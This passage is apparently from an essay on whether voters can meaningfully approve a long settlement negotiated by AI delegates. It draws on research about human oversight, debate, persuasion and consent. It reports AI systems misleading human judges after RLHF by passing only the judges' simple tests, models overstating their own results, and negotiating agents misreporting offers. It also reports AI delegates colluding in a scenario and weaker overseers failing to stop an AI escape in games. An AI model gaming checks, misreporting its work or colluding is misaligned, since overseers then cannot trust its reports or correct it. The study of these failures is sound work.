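Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to look hard than voters on a settlement would. Claude Code users are more critical of larger proposals, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. A plan resembles a settlement more closely than a single command does, since it comes less often and describes what the user will get. But the agent can quickly write another plan, so users lose little by refusing, and they may just want something different. The rejection rate does not measure how often they find a fault hidden in a plan they like.

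Permission requests also leave out much of what a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

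Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked each to judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
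| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of the added sentence is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point fall in harmful approvals to a 4-point rise. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. Voters would face the same kind of problem with clauses that interact across a long settlement.

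The sentence about the combined effect came from a separate monitor that recorded what the agent did, without relying on the agent's own account. People voting on a settlement would need something similar. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89 per cent of violations, so reviewers would get no warning about the other 11 per cent.

### Leaning on the machine, and against it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the territory case, a member who read the delegate's summary and never looked at schedule 14 would make the second mistake.

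People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, much like the players in the trading game who overruled good proposals from their AI adviser. The experiment measured only responses to advice people received, so it cannot show how often they miss what an adviser leaves out.

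*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice answered more questions than people without it and were right less often. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer better, but they still withheld answers far less often than people who had no AI. A fluent adviser that is always available could therefore make voters less likely to protect themselves by voting no on complicated measures, because it could remove their doubt without improving their judgement.

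*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations also reduce it when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, but otherwise they can increase it. A community could apply the first finding by writing down the least it would accept before its delegate returns with a text and a recommendation.

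### What training on approval teaches

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that score well, usually using an automatic stand-in for the raters. If raters cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged models' work before and after the models were trained on human feedback. The models answered questions about a long passage and wrote short programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. Training made the models barely more correct, but judges approved their answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and their programs 14 points more often. The share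 of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the reading task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

The programming result shows how this happens. In a pilot, judges checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues built a stand-in for the judges that rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Without being told to mislead anyone, the trained model wrote programs that passed the judges' tests but failed on harder cases. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

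A developer could accidentally repeat this by training delegates on past ratification votes. If voters always checked the water shares and seldom read the schedules, training would favour delegates that got the shares right and put the costs in the schedules, even if the delegates had no intention to deceive. However, the models in the experiment were small, and their judges worked alone for a few minutes. A community with two weeks and its own lawyers would catch more, so the size of the effect does not carry over directly.

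### Hearing the other side

One proposed remedy is to let two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less able judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues set out this idea in 2018, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones against an equally able opponent looking for flaws.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time unaided, 78 per cent after questioning a single AI adviser, and 88 per cent after a debate. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In tests with AI judges, making the single adviser more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

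The debaters' main advantage in this experiment was access to the story, and software confirmed for the judges which quotations were genuine. Voters on a settlement would already have the text but would lack the ability to foresee its effects, which no quotation can show.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a total of 507 people in conditions closer to the voters' position. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and the debaters were copies of a capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text to quote from. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

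The gain is real, but random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups and gave confident members more weight. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added no measurable improvement. This favours separate votes over group discussion, although a method with 65 per cent accuracy would still get about one decision in three wrong.

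A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's cognitive biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: longer speeches, technical jargon, faulty logic, or an early claim meant to fix the judge's first impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. Only 30 per cent of the judges could identify the side using a trick, and those who could were less likely to choose it.

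Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably enlarged the effect. A delegate with time to rehearse could screen its arguments in the same way. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. This gap is harder to interpret, because the study used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each.

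Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Nobody knows whether telling all judges to look for such evidence would help, but a ballot guide could be a cheap way to test this, for instance by printing the supporting clause next to each claim.

A single critique may help voters nearly as much as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges to mark solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding an AI critic improved the marking in three of five pairings of judge and debater, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at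 spotting errors, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. A single critique without rebuttals gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate.

For a ratification vote, this suggests giving every voter one independent critique of the settlement, which might come from a separate AI system. Each objection should be specific enough for voters to check against the text, such as "Schedule 14 permits dams above the valley" rather than "the settlement is unfair to the valley."

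### As the gap in ability widens

In most of these experiments, the judges were only somewhat less able than the systems they judged, or lacked only a text that the systems had. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the gap grows. It uses Elo ratings, the chess system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. Players with equal ratings each score 50 per cent on average, while a player rated 200 points below an opponent scores about 24 per cent, falling to about 9 per cent at 400 points and about 1 per cent at 800.

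Engels and colleagues had weaker AI systems try to catch stronger ones in four games. The overseer had to judge a debate, find harmful code hidden in a program, identify a secret enemy among the players, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. The researchers then calculated the best way to oversee a much stronger system in steps, with each trusted system checking a slightly stronger one that then becomes trusted itself. When the final system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer on a scale of general ability, the calculated chance of success was about one in two for debate and roughly one in ten for the other games. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

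All the overseers were AI systems, and the final figures are extrapolations from lines fitted to the results, so they do not predict how human voters would do. The more useful finding for ratification is that the outcome depended heavily on the task. In Engels and colleagues' model, skill at a task grows with general ability only between a floor and a ceiling. Below the floor, a player is helpless, like a toddler at chess. At the ceiling, extra ability brings no advantage, so two perfect players at noughts and crosses always draw.

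A superhuman delegate's advantage over voters is probably limited on the parts of a settlement that are easier to check than to write. For example, voters can add up the water shares with a calculator and catch a wrong total, however capable the delegate is. Skill at predicting how an automated enforcement body will behave over forty years has no obvious limit, so each increase in the delegate's ability would leave voters further behind.

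### Persuasion and accuracy

A delegate that needs a yes vote can try to persuade the voters as well as improve the deal. In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial shift in opinion remained, so a conversation at the start of a two-week campaign could still affect the vote.

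The models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to supply information made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. When told to supply information, one of the most persuasive models made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or about one every twenty seconds over nine minutes, which is far too fast for a listener to check.

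Hackenburg and colleagues then used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These models were told to persuade, and a delegate told only to inform voters might be more accurate. But a developer that judged its delegates by how many of their deals passed would be selecting for persuasion, whatever their instructions.

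Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than the best human debaters they could recruit. The debaters included four world debating champions, who chose their topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

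The AI's advantage came largely from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A community could therefore weaken a delegate's campaign by limiting how much the delegate may write to voters. The participants also heard only one side, and a real campaign would have opponents, possibly with their own AI systems.

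People who have been persuaded may not suspect it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 per cent of shoppers chose a sponsored product when an AI promoted it, compared with 22 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page. Only 22 per cent of the persuaded group noticed any bias, and they stood by their choices as often as people nobody had tried to persuade. Owners in Project Deal were similarly content with the prices a weaker agent got them. Voters' satisfaction with a settlement would therefore be weak evidence that it was a good one.

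### When the worker writes the report

An AI system can also describe its own work too favourably even when nobody has told it to persuade. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

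Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had measured the results and could compare them with the human method. Ratifiers cannot rerun the talks, so they could not tell whether "the best available terms" meant 15 per cent of what was possible. The negotiating agents that misreported offers to their own users are a plainer case of the same problem, since a transcript can at least expose a false report of what the other side said.

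### Theorems that readers need not follow

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to trust work that they could not have produced and may never understand. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The proof must be in a formal language and may run to millions of steps, but a reader who trusts the checker needs to understand only the theorem's statement.

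A child can understand the four-colour theorem, for example, although hardly anybody has followed its whole proof. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through far too many cases for anyone to check by hand, and some mathematicians were uneasy about relying on the computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that proof-checking software accepted.

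The reader still has to know exactly what the four colour theorem means. Countries that touch only at a single point do not count as neighbours. If they did, a round cake cut into seven slices would need seven colours, because all the slices meet in the middle. Each country must also be in one piece, so the theorem does not cover a map on which Alaska must be the same colour as the rest of the United States. A proof checker would also accept a proof based on the wrong definitions, because it compares the proof only with the formal statement, not with what the reader had in mind.

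Even where the statements are right, mathematicians have complained in 2026 that understanding is being lost. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real aim, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so submissions to the 2027 conference must include a video of an author explaining the work.

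The complaint does not cast doubt on the theorems, because a proof that nobody understands still establishes its result, and mathematicians can study it later at no risk. But a community that approved a permanent settlement without understanding it would have to live under it in the meantime, and might not notice when the conditions that made it a good deal no longer held. The community could borrow the conference's rule and require somebody other than the delegate to explain each chapter in public and answer questions before the vote. A delegate that knew this would have some reason to write chapters that a person can explain.

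### What a settlement would have to state

A settlement is harder to separate into a statement and a proof than a mathematical result is. In mathematics, the proof is usually the long part, and the reader can skip it. In the territory settlement, all nine hundred pages belong to the statement, because every clause binds the community. The proof corresponds to the delegate's argument that the clauses serve the community well, and a checker could examine that argument only if somebody first wrote down precisely what "serve the community well" means.

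Checking a settlement without understanding all of it is feasible for narrow promises, such as a ban on building in the valley, that proof-carrying contracts are meant to enforce. If a machine could verify such a promise against the whole text, members could rely on it after reading one line.

"This deal is good for you" is much harder to state formally. A natural version is that each household can expect to be at least as well off with the deal as without it. To make that exact, somebody must decide how to measure how well off a household is, what will happen if the community refuses, and how likely each possible future is. The result might be E[u(deal)] ≥ E[u(no deal)], where u is the household's own valuation of an outcome and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

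Suppose a household values the deal at 5 units above the status quo if the new upstream reservoir leaves the river flowing, and at 30 units below it if the valley dries out. If the chance of drying out is 10 per cent, the deal is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30, or 1.5 units, so the statement that it is better than the status quo is true. At 15 per cent, the deal is worth −0.25 units and the statement is false. The break-even risk is one in seven. A checker can confirm this arithmetic, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is 10 or 15 per cent. Estimating the risk requires knowledge of the river, and the estimate would probably come from the delegate.

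The figure of −30 is just as contestable. It has to express what a sacred valley is worth to people who may refuse to put any number on it. Two neighbours could give different figures, making the same deal good for one and bad for the other. The word "you" also needs a definition. A statement about the average member could be true even if the deal ruined a minority, while one about every member might be impossible to satisfy. Either would have to specify whether it covers people not yet born.

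Even a statement that settled all this would only compare accepting the deal with refusing it. A delegate could also produce a valid proof that no better deal was available, but the proof would have to assume what the neighbours would have signed, and the members could not test that assumption.

Voters could instead demand a checked proof that each narrow promise they care about has been kept. They would do best to list the promises before the talks begin, because a delegate that wrote the list could include only promises it had already kept. The proofs would not cover anything left off the list.

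## Whether approval without understanding makes a deal legitimate

Suppose the first community approves the territory settlement by a wide margin after an honest campaign, although hardly any voter could have explained schedule 14 or predicted what the reservoir would do. The neighbours start building and the automated body starts enforcing. Members who later suffer from the settlement have little to complain about if it counts as the community's own choice, but they may have a claim against somebody if it doesn't. Philosophers have argued longest about a similar question in medicine, where patients agree to operations they may barely understand.

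### What consent needs

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two meanings of informed consent. One is autonomous authorization, which a person gives when she substantially understands a proposal, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorizes someone to carry it out. The other is effective consent, which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. They illustrate the difference with nineteen-year-old twins, Carol and Martie. Martie needs a kidney after a car accident, and Carol, who has expected to face this choice for years, agrees to give one of hers after detailed discussions with the doctors. Carol has autonomously authorized the operation, but her consent is not effective because nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery in their state.

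Conversely, a vote on a settlement that nobody understands can satisfy every rule about notice and majorities without the voters having authorized the settlement in the first sense. Faden and Beauchamp note that health workers sometimes say "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature. They compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a school principal's spanking, since neither gives permission. Someone who authorizes an act takes on some responsibility for it and must understand that she is doing so.

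Faden and Beauchamp think it makes no difference where a proposal comes from, so they would not object to a settlement because an AI wrote it. Their standard is substantial understanding, which does not require voters to master every clause. But a member who had no idea that the river might dry up would not substantially understand a deal about a river valley. The standard is hard to meet at the scale of an electorate, even with the best aids to understanding from clinical trials, and some good settlements might never meet it.

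Their account does allow a patient to authorize her doctor to make all the decisions. A community could likewise knowingly vote to accept whatever its delegate negotiated. Members would then need to understand the risk of trusting the delegate, which would take less reading than nine hundred pages but would still be difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists usually disapprove of such blanket permission. It is easier to accept when the patient can take back control at any time, which voters on a permanent settlement could not do.

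Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), require less understanding from the person who consents. They argue that everyone has standing claims against other people, such as the claim not to be touched, and that consent waives particular claims for a particular purpose while leaving the rest in force. On this view, consent is required mainly to prevent force, deceit and exploitation. Patients do not have to understand every risk, as long as anyone who suspects abuse can easily get the relevant information.

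The territory vote could pass this test even if few members had read the text. But it would pass only if nobody had lied to or threatened the members, and if anyone could check the text and the record of the talks.

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) points out that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent does not extend to its consequences, even likely ones. Someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news. If members voted for "an equal division of the land, with the valley protected", they gave up their claim to the neighbours' half but did not agree to lose the river. Faden and Beauchamp's standard would therefore reject the vote, while O'Neill's would accept it, but only as permission for much less than the settlement contains.

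A good objection to treating consent mainly as a guard against abuse is that people can be owed a correction even when nobody has deceived them. A doctor who discovers that her patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if her first explanation was excellent and nobody suspects deceit. If a poll before the vote showed that most members believed nobody could build in the valley, an official who knew about schedule 14 would be wrong to keep quiet, even though the ballot papers were accurate.

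Some philosophers hold that consent is still valid despite poor comprehension if the person knows how little she understands and chooses with that in mind. A member might think, "I can't judge these schedules, but I trust the council's analysts and my children need somewhere to live." She is knowingly taking a risk, unlike a member who wrongly believes that the summary told her everything. On this view, voters' confidence matters as well as their knowledge. Access to AI advice seems to make people less willing to admit that they don't know.

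Refusal needs much less justification than approval. Doctors generally may not operate on a competent patient who says no, even if she has misunderstood the facts and there is no time to correct her. An uninformed no vote would likewise leave each community with the rights it already had. The neighbours could lose a lot, but they were never entitled to the agreement of the community that voted no.

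### Agreeing to terms that nobody has read

Karl Llewellyn, the American law professor who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, dealt with the same problem in printed form contracts. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he proposed that courts stop pretending that customers agree to the small print clause by clause. In his view, customers specifically agree to the few terms they bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of transaction. They also give "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, provided that it is not unreasonable or indecent and does not undermine the terms they bargained over. Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, argue that courts should treat Internet contracts the same way, combining Llewellyn's theory with the existing doctrines against unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms and terms that defeat a customer's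 reasonable expectations.

This fits a nine-hundred-page settlement better than either medical theory. Members would really have agreed to the division of the land, the water shares and the protection of the valley. The hundreds of pages on surveying and record-keeping would bind them too, because nothing in them is outrageous. Schedule 14 would not bind them, because its clause permitting building in the valley destroys the protection they agreed to. Nobody would have to show that an honest summary would have changed the vote, which the Minnesota grocery workers had to show.

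Llewellyn's rule needs some adapting, because a delegate bargained on the members' behalf. The closest equivalent to the bargained terms would be a list of promises printed on the ballot, or one that the community drew up before the talks. Whoever wrote the list would decide how much the rule protected.

A court can also strike a clause from a software licence without much harm to the seller. But the neighbours may have given up half the water in good faith to get schedule 14, and striking it would leave them with a deal they would never have signed. A court might then have to cancel the whole settlement, which is hard to do once people have built houses.

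Judges would also have to decide which terms are unreasonable. In a sale of farm machinery they can look at what other sellers do, but the first AI-negotiated settlements would have no customary terms for comparison. If five clauses were each harmless but together dried out the valley, a judge would have to foresee the combined effect that the voters missed. The rule also would not help members who got 30 units of water when they could have had 60, because 30 units is not an indecent term.

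### What treaty law will undo

The Vienna Convention lists the flaws in a state's consent that can let it escape a treaty. It covers only treaties between states, so the two communities would need their own rules, but the drafters might well start from this list.

| Ground | What the state must show | Why it misses an honest text that nobody understood |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It was wrong about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist at the time, and that was an essential basis of its consent | A bad forecast concerns the future |
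| Fraud | Another negotiating state deceived it into the treaty | Nobody lied |
| Corruption | Another negotiating state corrupted its representative | Nobody paid the representative |
| Coercion | Someone threatened its representative, or another state used or threatened force against it unlawfully | Nobody threatened anyone |

A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. That ground depends on the treaty's content, so voters' understanding is irrelevant to it. States cannot invoke other grounds, because the Convention allows challenges to a treaty's validity only under its own provisions.

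Error comes closest to helping the first community. A river forecast based on a false measurement of current groundwater would involve a mistake about an existing fact. But a state cannot plead error if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible error, so a ballot guide warning that "nobody has independently checked this forecast" could defeat the claim.

The fraud rule applies only to deceit by another negotiating state, a gap that matters more for AI delegates than it did for ambassadors. If the community's own delegate misled it, the neighbours could hold the community to the deal. In the AI 2027 scenario, two delegates conspire against both of their governments. The corruption rule probably would not apply there, because neither state corrupted the other's representative.

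Later events would also give a state little basis for leaving the treaty. A state may withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. It may not withdraw on this ground if the treaty establishes a boundary, which a permanent division of land might do. A state that learns of an error or fraud and carries on as before can lose the right to object.

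These rules are sensibly strict. If a state could leave a treaty because its legislators had not understood it, most states could leave most treaties, and their promises would be worth little. Like the Senate's review, the rules also rest on the assumption that each side's advisers can match the other side's drafters, so that a failure to understand is usually a government's own fault. The Convention has no rule for cases where this assumption is false.

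### Reasons that citizens can follow

A settlement with an automated enforcer is more like a constitution than a purchase, so theories of both consent and political legitimacy apply to it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests theories of legitimacy on a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited, constitutionally defined role. Citizens would reauthorize it at regular intervals, and it would at least try to carry out its mandate.

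Rost argues that rule by a superintelligence fails two philosophers' tests of legitimacy. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, so officials must justify their use of power with reasons that citizens can follow. Rost argues that citizens could not follow a superintelligence's reasons. For Jürgen Habermas, legitimate law must come out of discussion among free and equal citizens, and Rost argues that a superintelligence does not belong to the community that does the discussing.

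The argument depends on a distinction between opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to see, and incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even if they saw every step. Better tools might fix opacity. A judge's two-hundred-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. Rost thinks only incomprehensibility is a structural obstacle to legitimacy, and expects it in any system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways that people cannot.

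A delegate is in a better position than Rost's ruler because it only proposes. The reasons that justify a deal need not be the steps that led to it. A delegate might search a billion packages by methods nobody can follow, then offer one and explain that every household keeps its present water and nobody builds in the valley. Citizens can weigh that explanation, just as readers can use a theorem without following its proof. The difficulty returns when the only good reason for a term is a prediction people cannot assess, such as the river forecast. A community that took Rawls seriously could refuse such terms and accept a poorer deal.

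Habermas's test is harder for the ratification vote to meet. Members enact the settlement themselves, whereas Rost's citizens do not enact each of their ruler's decisions. But two AI systems wrote the settlement in an afternoon, and members may discuss it for two weeks without changing a word. Public debate before the talks about what the delegate should seek would come closer to what Habermas had in mind.

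Rost also describes how safeguards can fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to legislators who can judge its results and replace its leaders. Such checks work independently as long as the overseers are capable enough. If an AI system is far more capable than all of them, every check fails for the same reason. For the territory settlement, those checks would include the vote, the audit and the judge who later decides whether a clause was reasonable.

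One objection is that a theory built for democracies will always reject rule by something superhuman. Rost answers that the same tests produce mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and sentencing software partly failing on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the quality of decisions matters.

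### Whether an empty vote is worse than none

Critics of token human control argue that it can do more damage than openly leaving people out, partly because it shifts the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can land on a person who had little control over it. The operator protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the closing signal had been sent.

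Ratification could shift responsibility onto a whole electorate. If the river dries up, the neighbours and the delegate's developer can say that the members voted for the deal. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the members took on no responsibility, because they did not understand what they were authorizing. But courts and newspapers mostly go by effective consent, and by that standard the members are responsible.

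An approval can also make it harder for people to object later. A vote would make it easy to argue that the community had accepted the risks, and under treaty rules the community could lose any claim of error by continuing to comply. The experiments on fine print suggest that ordinary people similarly treat a signature as acceptance of clauses the signer didn't read.

Ben Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. Green proposes that an agency show evidence in advance that its form of oversight works, then submit that justification to democratic review. This remedy also ends in public approval, but of something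 people are better placed to judge. Members may not be able to assess schedule 14, but they can understand a report that 70 per cent of test voters approved a settlement with a ruinous clause planted in it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to worry about procedures that continue without giving people influence. It argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and soldiers, and that voting is only one of the things that keep institutions responsive. If AI took over most of that work, elections might continue while governments had less and less need to act on the results. David Duvenaud, a co-author, took part in a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, summarised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), and put the odds that things go well at about one in five. The argument concerns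 a future that no society has yet experienced. If it is right, a community could understand a settlement perfectly and its vote could still have no influence, because nobody would need its agreement.

### What even a poorly informed vote does

Defenders of voting point first to deterrence. A drafter who needs a majority has to avoid terms that voters would notice and reject, and has to publish the text, which gives analysts, journalists and one suspicious member the chance to find schedule 14. Without a vote, the text might never be published. Passive approval deters little, though, and users in the PRESENT tests who gave only stock replies gained nothing by doing so.

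Voting can also commit people to the result, and Simkin thought it made workplaces more stable. This helps when the deal is good, but commitment to a bad deal keeps people in it longer.

The most serious reply is that people rightly rely on experts. Plato thought that people should go to those able to govern as the sick go to a physician. A patient can reasonably trust her surgeon, and a member might reasonably trust her delegate. Rost finds some support for this in the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record.

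Surgeons earn trust because they treat many patients, their results show within months, and other surgeons can testify against them. An AI delegate would not automatically meet these conditions. It could build a record on small, reversible deals such as grazing rights, but its forty-year forecasts could not be scored until forty years had passed. Rost adds that a very capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it.

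Expertise also applies only to its own subject. A doctor knows more than a Jehovah's Witness about blood loss, but that gives her no authority over whether he should accept a transfusion that his religion forbids. The delegate may know far more than the members about rivers and still not know how much weight the valley should get against houses for the members' children. If the settlement presents that choice clearly, members can vote on it competently even if they know little hydrology.

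These replies give good reasons to hold a vote even when voters understand only part of the text, but much weaker reasons to let a yes vote settle every later dispute. The law could require majority approval before a settlement took effect, while still holding the developer liable for what its delegate concealed and letting members challenge losses that nobody had disclosed. The critics' complaints about blame and silence concern what institutions infer from an approval, and a community can write rules about that before it votes.

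### Handing the decision to AI

If AI systems came to make better decisions than people, the human vote might be the weak point. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for Forethought by a pseudonymous blogger who was a visiting scholar there, argues for this conclusion. It proposes that AIs eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. It also argues that people have a long record of terrible moral mistakes and would probably ignore good advice that they found strange.

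The essay sets conditions for handing the big decisions to AI systems. People should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and are willing to revise their values. The systems should also have done well on smaller decisions, such as running a company. An early handover should be reversible. Until the handover, people would make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

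Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping a human veto after the handover by comparing it to giving a novice a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would only make Carlsen play worse. The analogy works where everyone agrees on the aim and is certain of the expert's loyalty, as in Carlsen's case. But the members of the two communities disagree about what counts as a good settlement, and a vote is one of the few ways they have to tell the delegate that it has misjudged what they want. The essay also makes the handover depend on evidence that the delegate is loyal. While that evidence is missing, the case for a veto stands even on the essay's own terms.

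In one of the essay's routes to a handover, rival groups agree to let AIs decide because each thinks that it is right and that the AIs will therefore favour its priorities. Voters could approve such a deal unanimously by mistake. Suppose two groups would otherwise share 100 units equally, and each is 80 per cent sure that a wise AI would award everything to its own cause. Each expects 80 units from the handover and 50 without it, so both vote yes. But the estimates cannot both be right, and one group will get nothing. Bentham's Bulldog expects the AIs to work out a compromise if no moral view is objectively correct, which would soften the loss. Even then, the unanimous vote would only be evidence that both groups were optimistic.

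Governments have mostly taken the position that humans must always keep control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree to this principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, among other things. A Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action against uncontrolled superintelligence has more than 133,000 signatures.

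At the Seoul workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy. The one they rejected most was a prediction that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. The participants build or study tools for democratic decision-making, so the poll is weak evidence about the wider public. Their experience does suggest that people can reliably approve an AI's account of something they know firsthand. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, uses an AI chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, and receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches her experience.

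The two camps partly agree about the near future, since the essay also argues for keeping people in charge until AI systems have proved themselves. They disagree about whether AI systems can do so and whether people's say has any value beyond improving decisions. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation is only a means to good decisions. David Estlund, whom Rost cites, denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule.

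Burnham's principle does not specify what counts as control. Two communities that approved nine hundred pages they could not assess would have kept formal control, and a government could truthfully report that humans had made the final decision.

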